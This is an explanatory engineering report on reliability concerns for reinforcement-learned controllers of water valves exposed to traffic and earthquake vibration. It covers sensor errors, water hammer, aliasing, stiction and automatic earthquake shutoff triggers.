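# Safety and reliability of learned controllers for water-supply valves and other critical infrastructure exposed to ground vibration

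## How a water-supply valve is controlled, and what a learned controller changes

A learned controller is a control rule, often a neural network, that engineers obtain by training on data or in simulation instead of writing it themselves. Water utilities already automate many pumps and valves with older, much simpler rules. Researchers propose learned controllers for the same work, mainly because water demand is hard to predict and pumping and leakage cost money. These controllers are harder to evaluate where the ground shakes, because one tremor can disturb the sensor, the valve and the pipe together. No field trial of a learned controller on a water valve under ground vibration appears to exist, so the evidence comes from related cases: valves that close in earthquakes, research on water networks, process plants, building cooling systems and one precision instrument.

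### From sensor to valve

In a town fed by gravity from a hilltop tank, a valve on the main keeps the water pressure near a chosen value, the setpoint. When someone opens a hydrant, the flow rises and the pressure drops. A sensor registers the drop, and a transmitter turns it into an electrical signal, typically a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. The controller compares that signal with the setpoint and computes a command. An actuator, either a motor or an air-driven piston, then moves the valve. The *Control Valve Handbook* (2023), published by the valve manufacturer Emerson, calls this a closed loop because the controller keeps receiving the measured pressure and sending new corrections.

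Many valves have a smaller control loop inside the large one. A positioner compares the valve's actual position with the commanded one and drives the actuator until they match. The training text *Valve Actuators* describes an air-driven version in which a mechanical linkage cuts off the air supply once the valve reaches the commanded position. Without this inner loop, the valve may not go where the controller commands, because friction can hold it still and then let it jump (engineers call this stiction).

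The University of Kentucky's *Control Equipment* describes two kinds of valve that water utilities use, and the difference matters for learned controllers. The usual one is a pressure reducing valve, operated by the water's own pressure. A small pilot valve with a spring sets the downstream pressure, and turning a screw on the spring changes the setpoint. For remote control, a motor turns the screw. A typical motorised pilot covers 30 to 300 psi in 270 seconds, or 1 psi per second, so an operator who wants 5 psi more has the field computer run the motor for five seconds. On large gravity-fed mains, utilities sometimes fit a motor-driven butterfly valve instead, a disc that turns inside the pipe. The command to this valve is a percentage of opening.

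If the field computer or its radio link fails, the pressure reducing valve keeps regulating by itself to its last setpoint. The butterfly valve stays in its last position, so the pressure drifts with demand until somebody intervenes.

### Why neither open nor closed is always safe

Valves regulate flow and pressure, but crews also close them to stop the flow out of a broken pipe while they repair it. LibreTexts' *Valves*, a course text for water operators, treats this second use as the main purpose of valves in a water system. According to GlobalSpec's *Control Valve Actuators*, the actuator on an isolation valve usually has two positions, open and closed, while the actuator on a control valve moves in proportion to a signal and seldom rests fully open or fully closed. Some valves fall between the two, such as the altitude valve in the US military's design handbook *MIL-HDBK-1005/7A*, which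 closes when a tank is full and opens when pressure in the system falls, without a computer.

What such a valve should do when its power fails depends on where it is and what else is happening. If a tank's inlet valve sticks open, the tank can overflow, and if it sticks shut, the town can drain the tank. A valve upstream of a burst main should close, unless the same main feeds hydrants being used at a fire. Closing a valve also carries a health risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2021) links low or negative pressure in the pipes to contamination, and advises utilities to set low-pressure alarms so that they can issue boil-water notices quickly.

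Engineers therefore define "fail-safe" case by case. In Emerson's definition, it can mean fully closed, fully open or the last position, whichever protects the process and equipment. *Valve Failure Modes*, from an online instrumentation textbook, argues that the choice should depend on the risks of the process, not on habit. For example, if a valve supplying cooling water to a large engine fails open, the engine runs cool and wastes some fuel, but if it fails closed, the engine overheats. The hardware depends on which failure position is needed. A spring can drive an air-powered valve open or closed when the air supply fails, but an electric valve typically stops where it is.

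### The PID rule

The conventional controller in such a loop is the PID controller, whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. Lecture slides from Lund University give the formula:

u(t) = kp · e(t) + ki · ∫ e(τ) dτ + kd · de/dt

Here u is the command to the valve, e is the error (setpoint minus measurement), and the integral runs from the start to the present. An engineer tunes the constants kp, ki and kd.

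Suppose the setpoint is 40 metres of water, roughly 4 bar, and the sensor reads 37, so the error is 3 metres. With kp at 2 percentage points per metre, the proportional term contributes 6 points of opening. On its own, this term tends to leave the pressure slightly off target, because its contribution vanishes when the error does. The integral term corrects this by summing past error. While the pressure is below the setpoint, the sum keeps growing and the valve keeps opening, so the loop can settle only at zero error (or with the valve fully open, in which case no controller can help). The derivative term responds to how quickly the error is changing. The Lund slides describe it as prediction by linear extrapolation, a time kd/kp ahead. They also list as drawbacks of feedback in general that it can make a system unstable and that it feeds sensor noise into the plant. The derivative term is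 the most exposed to noise, since noise changes fast.

### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

A learned controller replaces the PID formula with a trained function, called the policy, that still takes in measurements and outputs commands. Engineers usually train the policy by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

MathWorks' teaching example *Water Distribution System Scheduling Using Reinforcement Learning* trains a policy to control the pumps for a simulated tank, 7 metres high, that supplies a town. The policy reads the water level and runs zero, one, two or three pumps. At every step it loses one point per running pump, ten points if the tank is within 10 centimetres of full, and ten if less than 10 centimetres of water remains. Training lasts 1,000 episodes, each covering four simulated days with a different starting level and random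 variation in demand. Early choices are largely random. A neural network gradually learns to estimate the long-run reward of each choice at each water level, and the finished policy takes the choice with the highest estimate. In 30 test simulations it beat a simple rule that switches pumps on according to the water level.

That reward gives one step with a nearly empty tank the same penalty as running ten pumps for one step. The designer chose this trade-off between electricity use and a town without water, without measuring either side of it. Training will favor any behavior that scores well under these weights, even if it leaves the tank nearly empty.

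Ledesma, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2020), in *Optimal Control for Water Distribution Networks with Unknown Dynamics*, went a step closer to real pipes. They trained a tank-level controller on a simulation of the network at Bjerringbro, a Danish town, and then ran it on a scale network in a laboratory at Aalborg University. They minimise a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed, and after each batch of measurements they revise its estimate:

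new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (cost just paid + γ × estimated cost from the next state)

The learning rate α sets how far new data can shift the old estimate, and γ, just under 1, sets how much future outcomes count. The resulting policy is a single equation, u = −Kx, where x contains the tank level, the target level and the accumulated error, and u is the flow from the pumps. This is nearly the same as the proportional and integral parts of a PID controller, except that the numbers in K come from training. A learned controller can therefore be easy to understand, although most proposals use neural networks with far more numbers than anyone can read.

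The method must deliberately disturb the pumps while it gathers data, and in the simulation the tank level oscillated until the policy had improved. Such oscillation would matter less in a laboratory than in a working water supply.

### Moving the valve or choosing the setpoint

A policy can sit in either of two places in the loop, and they match the two kinds of valve hardware above.

In the first, the policy commands the valve's position. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built such a policy for valves that carry chilled water for hotel cooling, not drinking water. Every five minutes it takes 21 inputs, including temperatures, weather and valve feedback, and returns an opening between 0 and 100%. The reward deducts points for discomfort, for energy use above a target, for moving the valve and for holding it open. It gives no bonus for using less energy than the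 target, because the policy could then earn reward by closing the valve while the rooms overheated. A water utility that rewarded only low leakage would create a similar problem, because a policy could nearly eliminate leaks by removing the pressure from a main. A fixed limit outside the policy restricts each change to 10 percentage points. So far the policy has run only in shadow mode, where the system logs its recommendations for 104 units but executes none of them.

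In the second arrangement, the learned part picks a setpoint and a conventional controller operates the valve. Ortega-Ballesteros, Muñoz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Time-Controlled Critical Point in Pressure Reducing Valves*, tested this on the water supply of Noja, a Spanish seaside town whose population rises from 2,650 to as many as 80,000 in summer. The system tries to hold a target pressure at the critical point, the place in the network where pressure first falls too low. The operator's targets range from 22 metres of water at night to 33 by day. A statistical time-series model, fitted to logged pressures, predicts how the pressure there relates to the pressure at the valve outlet at each hour. An electronic controller adjusts the outlet setpoint accordingly, ignoring errors smaller than half a metre. In the field test, the measured pressures did not differ significantly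 from the targets. The model is far simpler than a neural network and doesn't use reinforcement learning, but it regulated a valve in a working water supply, which few learned controllers have done.

The second arrangement looks safer, mostly because equipment that utilities understand still makes the fast corrections, and because a setpoint is easy to limit. In the simulated network of *WaterAdmin* (2026), where AI agents manage the supply, each valve's setting can move only between 8 and 50 psi. A setting within such limits can still be a bad one. Customers in that simulation receive their full demand only above 60 psi, so a valve that reduces pressure by 50 psi could still leave a street on high ground short of water.

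### Water hammer

A valve can also do damage by reaching the right position too quickly. Water in a long main is heavy, and stopping it abruptly sends a pressure wave back up the pipe. This is water hammer. The standard estimate is the Joukowsky formula, which Walters, in *Can You Trust the Joukowsky Equation for Waterhammer?*, sets out for practising engineers:

pressure rise = density × wave speed × change in velocity

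The wave speed depends on the pipe, and softer walls slow the wave. *Optimizing intermittent water supply in urban pipe distribution networks* (2015) uses 1,200 metres per second in a test case. At that wave speed, instantly stopping water that is moving at 1 metre per second raises the pressure by 1,000 × 1,200 × 1 = 1,200,000 pascals, or 12 bar. A main already at 4 bar would reach 16 bar.

How quick is "at once"? The wave travels from the valve to the reservoir, reflects, and comes back as relief. If the valve has shut before the relief arrives, the full rise has already built up. For a pipe of length L and wave speed c the round trip takes 2L/c, and Leon, in *Water hammer Flows*, a university lecture, uses this as the line between sudden and gradual closure. For a pipe 1,200 metres long it is 2 × 1,200 / 1,200 = 2 seconds. Above that, Leon estimates the rise as density × length × velocity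 / closing time:

| Closing time | Estimated rise in a 1,200 m pipe at 1 m/s |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds or less | 12 bar |
| 10 seconds | 1.2 bar |
| 10 minutes | 0.02 bar |

The gradual formula is rough near the 2-second boundary, where it gives 6 bar, half the Joukowsky figure. It also assumes that the flow slows evenly. Flow through a real valve may not fall in proportion to the valve's travel, so even a slow closure may stop most of the flow during a short part of the movement.

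The actual figure can be higher than 12 bar. Walters reports an experiment on a 102-metre copper tube in which the formula gave a peak of 171 metres of head, but the actual peak was about 235 metres because pockets of vapour formed and then collapsed. Reflections within a branching network, such as a town's water supply, can also raise the pressure above the formula's value.

Utilities limit surges mechanically. The University of Kentucky page notes that motor-driven butterfly valves sometimes take ten minutes for full travel for this reason. The gearing limits the valve's speed whatever the controller commands, which is useful with a learned controller because its training may never have included a surge. The Noja equipment samples pressure every 10 seconds, so it can miss a wave with a 2-second round trip. Simulators can miss these waves too. *WaterAdmin* and *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a test suite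 in which a policy runs the pumps of a simulated town, both use EPANET, which computes a series of steady flows and leaves out pressure waves. A policy trained there is not penalized for the surge caused by slamming a valve shut. Limiting valve movement per control cycle helps only in part. The hotel policy can move a valve by at most 10 points every five minutes, but within each step the valve travels as fast as its motor allows.

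### Safety and reliability

Safety means the system does not harm people, property or the environment, and reliability means the service continues. Papers on water networks often do not clearly distinguish the two. For example, Ledesma and colleagues write that their controller considers only "safety", by which they mean guaranteeing supply to users, which is reliability.

Safety and reliability can conflict. Shutting a main after a burst protects the street below but cuts off everyone beyond the valve. They also overlap, since a long enough loss of supply becomes dangerous because of contamination or dry hydrants. They require different evidence. Average performance over many ordinary days is good evidence of reliability, so a year of keeping the pressure within half a metre of target is a reason to place some trust in a controller's reliability. But that record provides almost no evidence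 about whether the controller would close a valve in two seconds after one bad reading.

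## How ground vibration and harsh conditions disturb the valve and its sensors

Many valve chambers lie under or beside roads, so traffic shakes the ground around them every day, mostly without harm. Vibration becomes a problem when it produces a sensor reading that the controller acts on, which can happen whether or not the pressure in the main has changed.

### Trucks, rollers, blasts and earthquakes

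Engineers describe ground vibration by its frequency, in cycles per second (hertz, Hz), and by the highest speed that a point in the ground reaches, the peak particle velocity. Earthquake records more often give peak ground acceleration, as a fraction of g, the acceleration of gravity. Caltrans' *Transportation and Construction Vibration Guidance Manual* (2020), from California's transport department, gives the conversion for a steady vibration:

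peak acceleration = 2π × frequency × peak velocity

Multiplying the ground's velocity by 2π × frequency gives its acceleration, and dividing by the same factor gives the distance it moves. Caltrans places most traffic and construction vibration between 10 and 30 Hz, centred near 15 Hz. *Groundborne Noise and Vibration Modeling* (2019), an appendix to a Californian environmental review, lists a ground velocity of 1.9 millimetres per second for a loaded truck 25 feet (7.6 metres) away. At 15 Hz, the acceleration is 2π × 15 × 1.9, or about 180 mm/s² (0.02 g).

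The best-documented earthquake relevant to this report, of magnitude 5.8, struck Virginia on 23 August 2011, about 11 miles from the North Anna nuclear plant. Bhargava, Heacock and Hendrixson (2015), in *Mineral, Virginia USA MW 5.8 Earthquake of 2011*, describe the plant's instrument records from the base of a reactor building.

| Source | Main frequencies | Duration of strong shaking | Peak velocity | Peak acceleration |
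|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded truck at 7.6 m | 10–30 Hz | a few seconds at most | 1.9 mm/s | 0.02 g |
| Vibratory roller at 7.6 m | 10–30 Hz | as long as the work lasts | 5.3 mm/s | 0.05 g |
| Blast at a suggested limit for newer houses | 10–30 Hz | short | 51 mm/s | 0.5 g |
| Virginia earthquake at North Anna | 2–10 Hz | 1 to 3 seconds | about 80 mm/s | 0.26 g |

The accelerations in the first three rows were calculated by assuming shaking at 15 Hz, and the earthquake's velocity by assuming 5 Hz. These values are rough because real shaking mixes many frequencies. The 5 Hz used for the earthquake is within the 2 to 10 Hz range that Bhargava and colleagues consider most damaging to equipment.

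No single column ranks the sources properly. A blast at the limit has nearly twice the earthquake's acceleration but moves the ground only about half a millimetre, compared with 2 or 3 mm for the earthquake. Peak acceleration also exaggerated the danger at North Anna, where it was more than double the plant's design value of 0.12 g but inspectors found no damage to any safety system.

Trucks and rollers shake a valve less the farther away they are. By Caltrans's rule of thumb for ordinary firm soils, vibration is inversely proportional to distance raised to the power 1.5. The truck's vibration is therefore eight times weaker at 30 metres than at 7.6 metres, and at 30 metres it is about the least that people can feel. An earthquake can shake a valve however far it is from the road, along with any backup in the same chamber.

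### When the water itself moves

If a pipe jerks along its length, the water inside must accelerate too, and the pressure at a closed valve changes by roughly density × acceleration × length of the water column. For 20 metres of pipe at the North Anna peak acceleration of 2.6 m/s², that is 1,000 × 2.6 × 20 = 52,000 pascals, about half a bar, or 5 metres of water.

This estimate treats the water as a rigid block. It fails when the shaking matches the rate at which pressure waves travel back and forth in the main, because each push then adds to the last. Environmental Quality Systems' *Development of Methodology for Retrofitting Water Lifelines for Improved Seismic Resistance* (1985), a review for the US National Science Foundation, cites a calculation that a moderate earthquake could raise the pressure by as much as 435 psi (30 bar), two and a half times the surge in the earlier example from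 instantly stopping water moving at 1 metre per second. The calculation used a simplified one-dimensional model, but surges have blown out the housings of real water meters and air valves.

A sensor that reports such a surge is working properly, but a controller can still do harm by responding, because a one-second surge ends before a motor-driven valve has moved far.

An earthquake can make water slosh in a tank and cause a false trip, which is a protective action taken when none is needed. On 22 November 2016, an earthquake stopped the cooling of a spent fuel pool at the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant (The Japan Times, 2016). Level sensors had registered a change in a tank that feeds the pool, and an automatic system shut the cooling off. The operator, TEPCO, thought the earthquake had probably shaken the water in the tank. Staff found no leak and restarted the cooling after about 100 minutes,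 by which time the pool had warmed by 0.2 degrees.

Something similar happened on the night of 16 March 2022, when pool cooling at Unit 5 of the neighbouring Daiichi plant shut down automatically, according to TEPCO's *March 16, 2022 Earthquake Information* (2022). Puddles near the pool suggested sloshing, although TEPCO did not name it as the cause of the shutdown. TEPCO also reported automatic cooling shutdowns at two pools at Daini. Operators, too, tend to stop equipment after an earthquake until they have checked it. Asia News Network (2022) reports that they stopped the cooling at Daiichi's Unit 2 after finding an abnormality in a connected tank, and restarted it the next morning.

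Alarms after an earthquake should not be ignored, even though some are false. More than three hours after the shock, firefighters judged every fire alarm at Daini that night to be false. But at Daiichi a tank was leaking in a stream as thick as two pencils, and the level in another was falling by 55 millimetres an hour. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, the earthquake also shifted some storage tanks by 2 to 10 centimetres, without leaks. EPA's *Earthquake Resilience Guide for Water and Wastewater Utilities* (2018), however, notes that a water utility's tank moved and severed its own piping in the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California.

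Pipes can also break the valve. Environmental Quality Systems recounts that in the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, also in California, the ground pushed mains into their gate valves hard enough to split some of the valves in half. The same review reports that stress at branches and connections can be 10 to 12 times the stress in the pipe, even without an earthquake. A sensor's connection to the main is a small branch. If it snaps off, the sensor may read almost zero while the main is still full, and a controller set to hold pressure would open the valve fully.

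### Sensors, relays and positioners

In most pressure sensors, the water pushes on a flexible part. Because that part has mass, it lags behind when the housing accelerates, which produces a signal even if the water pressure hasn't changed.

In *Seismic Vibration Tests on GE-MAC Type 555 D/P Transmitters*, Sadofski and Burnham (1973) measured how shaking affects differential-pressure transmitters. They ran the tests at General Electric, on instruments for two American nuclear plants. They bolted the transmitters to the ram of a heavy machine tool and shook them at up to 1 g, between 0.38 and 2.3 Hz. At 1 g in the worst direction, one transmitter's output swung by about 9 to 13% of its span (the range it covers), peak to peak. A second, with a narrower range, swung by up to about 5%. Neither had a measurable shift in calibration afterwards.

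The first transmitter's span was 800 inches of water, about 20 metres, so a 13% swing is 2.6 metres, or 1.3 metres each way. A PID controller with the gain from the earlier example, 2 percentage points of opening per metre, would move its command by 2.6 percentage points each way, in step with the shaking. At 0.2 g, closer to the North Anna shaking, the swing was under 2% of span, or less than 0.4 metres. The controller at Noja does not respond to errors below half a metre, so it would not have moved its valve.

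In separate tests at 16 to 35 Hz, with accelerations of up to 5.5 g, the reading changed by 0.3% or less. Traffic should therefore disturb such an instrument far less than an earthquake does. However, these faster tests used a voltmeter, which may have averaged out rapid swings that the oscilloscope used in the slow tests would have shown. The instruments are also half a century old, and a modern sensor may perform better or worse.

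A pressure sensor can pass a seismic test and still give wrong readings during an earthquake. McElhaney and Miller (1980), in *Equipment Qualification Test Report*, tested three pressure transmitters for the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse. To pass, a transmitter's output could stray by up to 10% of span while the table shook, provided that normal accuracy returned afterwards. All three passed, though Westinghouse withheld the individual readings. On a sensor that covers 0 to 10 bar, a 10% error is 1 bar, or 10 metres of water, which would lead the same PID controller to change the valve opening by 20 points. That tolerance may suit an alarm set far from normal operation, but it is too loose for a control loop that tries to stay within half a metre of its target.

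At North Anna, the instruments caused more trouble than any structural damage. Both reactors shut down automatically about 11 seconds after the earthquake, according to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission timeline in *North Anna Power Station, Unit Nos. 1 and 2* (Sreenivas, 2013). The protective circuit had registered a rapid fall in neutrons. Bhargava and colleagues trace this signal partly to movement of the detectors and the structure around the core, and partly to a slight but real change in the reaction itself.

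About a second later, the shaking tripped pressure relays on the plant's transformers, which cut off its outside power. Restoring that power to all four safety circuits took about nine hours, and one backup generator had to stop after 49 minutes because of a coolant leak that the regulator blamed on poor maintenance instructions. The regulator estimated about a 2 in 10,000 chance that these events could have led to core damage at Unit 1, far above its threshold of concern, which is about 1 in a million. Excluding possible damage to equipment from the shaking lowered the estimate by only about 1%. Almost all the added risk came from the loss of power and from equipment that was out of service for other reasons.

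Water utilities use relays too. Environmental Quality Systems lists relay and switch "chatter" among the kinds of earthquake damage recorded at pumping stations, where it made connected systems fail. During chatter, the metal contacts bounce, opening and closing for an instant. Many control circuits latch, so one brief pulse starts a motor, which then runs until a separate signal stops it. Even a very short bounce could therefore send a valve through its full travel.

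The General Electric and Westinghouse tests covered transmitters, so they did not measure the error of a shaken positioner. The likely fault is a slipped linkage. If vibration loosens a clamp and the linkage slips by 5 points, the positioner will drive the valve 5 points away from the commanded opening and report that the valve is at the commanded opening. A pressure controller with an integral term will slowly correct the error. If the controller commands an opening without checking the resulting pressure, the error will remain until a technician finds it.

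Finally, the power or the radio link may fail. EPA warns of damage to power lines, transformers and generators. After the 1964 Alaska earthquake, two structurally undamaged wells stood idle because they had lost emergency power.

### How a fast vibration becomes a slow pressure swing

A digital controller reads its sensor at intervals, and this creates an error that has nothing to do with broken equipment. Suppose that a pump near the valve turns at 594 revolutions per minute, or 9.9 per second, and shakes the sensor so that its reading swings by 1 metre each way. The controller takes 10 readings a second. Reading number n comes at n/10 seconds, when the vibration stands at:

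sin(2π × 9.9 × n/10) = sin(2πn − 2π × 0.1 × n/10) = −sin(2π × 0.1 × n/10)

The term 2πn is a whole number of turns, so it drops out, leaving a swing at 0.1 Hz, or one every 10 seconds, with the full size of 1 metre. The vibration completes 99% of a cycle between two readings, so each reading falls slightly earlier in the cycle than the last, and together the readings trace a slow wave, an effect called aliasing. The PID controller would open and close the valve by 2 points every 10 seconds, and the valve's movement would then produce a real pressure swing where none had existed.

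Sampling captures a frequency correctly only if it is below half the sampling rate, which is 5 Hz here. Typical traffic and construction vibration is all above that limit, but its frequency varies, so after sampling it would look more like random scatter than a regular wave. Pumps and other machines that run at constant speed are more likely to produce a slow false oscillation that looks real.

A controller that samples slowly can also miss an earthquake's strong shaking. At North Anna, the strong shaking lasted 1.0 to 3.1 seconds, depending on direction, so a controller with Noja's 10-second interval would have had a 10 to 31% chance of taking a reading during it. If it did, it might have used that reading for the next 10 seconds, even after the strong shaking had stopped.

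Software can't repair aliased readings, because the numbers are identical to those that a genuine 0.1 Hz pressure swing would produce. Any calculation that removed the false swing would remove a real one as well. The filter has to act on the electrical signal before the controller samples it. The simplest kind, a resistor and a capacitor, lets through this fraction of a vibration at frequency f:

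1 / √(1 + (f/fc)²)

Here fc is the cut-off frequency, which the designer chooses. The filter's output also trails a steadily changing pressure by 1/(2π × fc) seconds.

| Cut-off frequency | Share of the 9.9 Hz vibration that remains | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 10% | 0.16 s |
| 0.1 Hz | 1% | 1.6 s |

The filter unavoidably delays real drops in pressure, because it suppresses fast changes by making its output depend on recent readings as well as the current one. Following a sudden burst, the 0.1 Hz filter shows 63% of the drop after 1.6 seconds and 95% after nearly 5 seconds.

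In a closed loop, delayed readings can cause oscillation. The valve keeps opening in response to an old, low reading after the pressure has recovered, so the pressure overshoots, and then the same thing happens in the other direction. The engineer has to reduce the gain to prevent this, which slows the controller further. A steeper filter removes more of the vibration for a given cut-off but usually adds more delay.

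Filtering suits tank levels better than pressures. By standard wave theory, water 5 metres deep in a rectangular tank 10 metres long sloshes back and forth about once every 3.7 seconds. A filter with a delay of one minute would reduce the sloshing in the level reading to about 1% of its size. The filtered reading would lag a real fall of 55 millimetres an hour, like the one at Daiichi, by less than a millimetre. At Daini in 2016, TEPCO estimated that the pool would have taken about seven days without cooling to reach its temperature limit, so it could have tolerated a one-minute delay. A pump drawing from an emptying tank might not have tolerated that delay, which may be why the system acted so quickly.

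### Slow damage and the sticking valve

The sensor manufacturer Setra warns in *What Does Shock & Vibration do to a pressure transducer?* that a pressure sensor can fail by fatigue after many low-level shocks, even if none would have damaged it alone. At one truck a minute, more than 500,000 trucks pass in a year. Setra adds that closing a valve quickly also shocks the sensor, through water hammer. A controller that moves its valve abruptly may therefore wear out the sensor it depends on.

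Corrosion thins pipes and makes them more likely to leak in an earthquake. Environmental Quality Systems reports that after the 1969 earthquake at Santa Rosa, California, steel mains leaked at ten times the system's normal rate, mainly where they had corroded. Earthquakes can also let grit into the system suddenly. In the San Fernando earthquake, a landslide toppled a reservoir's outlet tower, and sand, gravel and rocks entered through the broken intake and damaged pumps, instruments and controls. Finer grit scores valve seats and can block the narrow tube to a pressure sensor, which may then keep reporting an old pressure.

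Errors caused by moisture are harder to notice. A 4 to 20 milliamp circuit has a span of 16 milliamps, so if damp terminals leak 0.16 milliamps around the transmitter, the reading rises by 1% of span, which is 1 metre of water on a sensor covering 0 to 10 bar. The integral term then holds the reading at 40 metres and the real pressure at 39 indefinitely. Temperature can shift a reading in the same way, and cold also stiffens the grease and seals in the valve.

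Wear, grit and stiff seals increase friction, and friction combined with integral action can produce an oscillation that never dies out. For example, a valve might stay still until the command has changed by 3 points, then jump. This example omits the proportional term to keep the arithmetic simple, and the integral term adds 0.1 points of opening per second for each metre of error.

The pressure is 39.6 metres and the setpoint is 40. The error of 0.4 metres raises the command by 0.04 points per second, but friction holds the valve still. After 75 seconds the command has risen by 3 points, the actuator overcomes the friction, and the valve jumps. The pressure rises to 40.4 metres. The error then has the opposite sign, so the command falls at the same rate, and 75 seconds later the valve jumps back.

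The cycle repeats every two and a half minutes, which makes over 1,100 jumps a day. Each jump adds wear, which may increase friction. Halving the integral constant only doubles the length of the cycle, because any remaining error will eventually add up to 3 points. Ignoring small errors, as the Noja controller does, would stop the cycle but leave the pressure 0.4 metres off target, so repairing the valve would be better.

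A little vibration can also reduce stiction by helping a stuck part to slide, and engineers sometimes add a small, rapid oscillation to a valve's command for this purpose. A valve beside a busy road might therefore move more freely by day than at night, and a controller tuned or trained on daytime data would have to handle more stiction at night than that data included.

### Which faults depend on the controller

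No controller can regulate pressure if the valve has split in half or its motor has no power. A biased sensor is nearly as bad if it is the only one, because neither a PID controller nor a neural network can distinguish a false reading of 40 metres from a true one. Adding a second sensor in another chamber helps more than improving the control rule.

The effect of a frozen reading, by contrast, depends almost entirely on how the controller uses it. Suppose the radio link fails when the last reading is 37 metres and the valve is half open. A PID controller that keeps using the old reading sees a permanent error of 3 metres. With the integral constant above, it opens the valve by 0.3 percentage points per second and reaches fully open in under three minutes, whatever the real pressure is. A controller that checks the age of each reading can hold the valve in position instead. The spring-and-pilot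 pressure reducing valve avoids the problem, though real surges and friction still affect it.

Whether the controller uses the rate of change matters just as much. At 1.13 Hz, the reading from the General Electric transmitter that swung by 1.3 metres each way would have changed by up to 9 metres per second. A derivative term of 1 point per metre per second would turn that into 9 points of valve movement, over three times what the proportional term contributes. The engineer can calculate this beforehand and set the derivative constant to zero. The protective circuit that shut down the North Anna reactors also acted on a rate of change.

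A learned controller may handle these disturbances better or worse than a PID controller, depending partly on its inputs. The hotel cooling policy uses feedback from the valve, so a slipped linkage can directly corrupt its decisions, whereas a PID controller that uses only pressure never receives the faulty signal. Extra inputs can also help, since a policy with an accelerometer could in principle learn to discount the pressure reading while the ground shakes, if its training included enough shaking. But a neural network has no single constant, like a PID controller's derivative gain, that an engineer can look up to see how far the valve will move when a reading jumps.

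## Deciding whether to close a valve when the ground shakes

In January 1995 an earthquake broke the water pipes of Kobe, Japan, in about 4,200 places. Two-thirds of the reservoir sites serving the urban area drained within six hours, while more than 148 fires started. A year earlier, after the Northridge earthquake, staff at the Los Angeles water department expected reservoirs to drain through broken mains. They kept key mains open anyway so that a neighbouring community could fight its fires, and that community had no major fires. *Reliability and Restoration of Water Supply Systems for Fire Suppression and Drinking* (Ballantyne and Crouse, 1997) describes both cases.

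A reservoir's outlet valve can do harm whether it is open or closed. If it stays open when mains downstream are broken, the town loses its stored water. If it closes, hydrants, sprinklers and hospitals lose their supply immediately, and the low pressure may let contaminants into the pipes. Firefighters need the water in the first hours, and residents may need it for drinking for a week or more.

Staff can weigh whether to close a valve only if they have time, and Ballantyne and Crouse warn that a reservoir may drain in as little as 15 to 30 minutes. After the 1987 Whittier earthquake in California, a crew reached a tank and closed its valve before the tank drained. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, crews did not reach the critical valves of San Francisco's separate firefighting system in time. Some utilities therefore let an automatic trigger close the valve.

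### Local shaking above a threshold

The simplest trigger is a motion sensor with a fixed limit. Japanese manufacturers sell systems with this trigger for the water tanks of buildings. In Yoshitake's *Emergency Shutoff System*, a sensor inside a control box closes the valve when horizontal acceleration reaches 200 gal (200 cm/s², or about 0.2 g). The box also stops the pump, and a battery keeps it working for about five hours in a power cut. The smallest valves close within 4 seconds and the largest within 45 seconds. Someone reopens the valve by pressing a button.

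An acceleration of 200 gal corresponds to "5 upper" on the Japanese intensity scale, the level at which structures may suffer damage, according to the Japan Water Research Center's guide *受水槽用緊急遮断弁について教えてください* (2016). Some valves need no electricity, such as the one in Venn's *緊急遮断弁*, in which a mechanical sensor releases a spring that shuts the valve. Installers fix the sensor to a solid wall or stand, away from the piping, so that a vibrating pipe cannot trip it.

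The loaded truck in the previous section, 7.6 metres away, produces about 18 gal and the roller about 50 gal, so a valve set to close at 200 gal would stay open for both. The Virginia earthquake, at about 255 gal, would have closed it, although the earthquake left North Anna's safety systems undamaged. The blast, at about 480 gal, would also have closed it. Because the blast had the higher peak acceleration, any limit low enough to close the valve in that earthquake would also close it in that blast.

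### Excess flow

A flow trigger closes the valve when the flow out of the reservoir exceeds a limit, as it can when a main breaks. Vibration from a roller working nearby doesn't set it off. But fire engines drawing on hydrants also raise the flow, so a low limit could cut off firefighters' water just as they start work. A limit above the largest expected fire demand avoids this but misses smaller breaks.

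Excess-flow valves on household gas pipes can also miss leaks. Installers size them to trip at a flow above the combined demand of all the appliances, so a leak below that flow never trips them (California Seismic Safety Commission, *Improving Natural Gas Safety in Earthquakes*, 2002).

A flow trigger must also wait long enough to distinguish a lasting outflow from a brief surge, but relatively little water is lost in that time. Wakayama Prefecture's *県民の命を守る水の確保事業の取扱いについて* normally allows a subsidy for a shutoff valve only if the reservoir holds at least 1,000 cubic metres. If a reservoir of that size would drain in 30 minutes, it loses 0.56 cubic metres per second, so a two-minute wait loses 67 cubic metres, or 7% of the water. If it would drain in six hours, the same wait loses about 0.6%. A valve can also close slowly enough to avoid water hammer without losing much water.

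### Early warning and Grants Pass

ShakeAlert, run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), covers California, Oregon and Washington. Its sensors detect an earthquake near its origin, and it sends an alert that can arrive before the slower, more damaging waves. In *Preparing for the Big One*, a talk to water utilities, Missett (2023) gives typical warning times of seconds to tens of seconds and cautions that places near the epicentre may get the alert late. RH2 Engineering's *RH2 Marks Three Years of Successful ShakeAlert™ Installations* (2021) reports that the signal reaches a utility within 3 seconds of the earthquake's start. Damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres per second, so they would take about 10 seconds to reach a reservoir 35 kilometres away, leaving about 7 seconds after the signal arrives.

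Grants Pass, a city in southwestern Oregon, uses ShakeAlert warnings to close water valves automatically. Its water division serves over 10,000 customers and set the system up with a licensed company, according to ShakeAlert. WaterISAC's *The Benefits of USGS’s Earthquake Early Warning System for Critical Infrastructure* (2022) notes that the system closes valves at the city's reservoirs, among others. Missett describes a similar project at an unnamed utility, where preset thresholds determine whether reservoir outlet valves close partly or fully, which takes less than a minute. That project cost $17,000 between 2018 and 2022.

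With 7 seconds of warning, a valve that needs most of a minute to close will still be moving when the strong shaking arrives. Starting early also saves little water. Closing 20 seconds earlier would save 11 of the 1,000 cubic metres in the example above, and only if the mains broke immediately. Missett gives a better reason to act on the warning, which is to move the valve before the earthquake cuts the power or damages equipment. The warning helps less if the valve has its own spring or battery.

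A utility can get more warning by choosing a lower alert threshold, because an earthquake's magnitude grows as the rupture continues. But it will also close its valves for more earthquakes that cause no damage.

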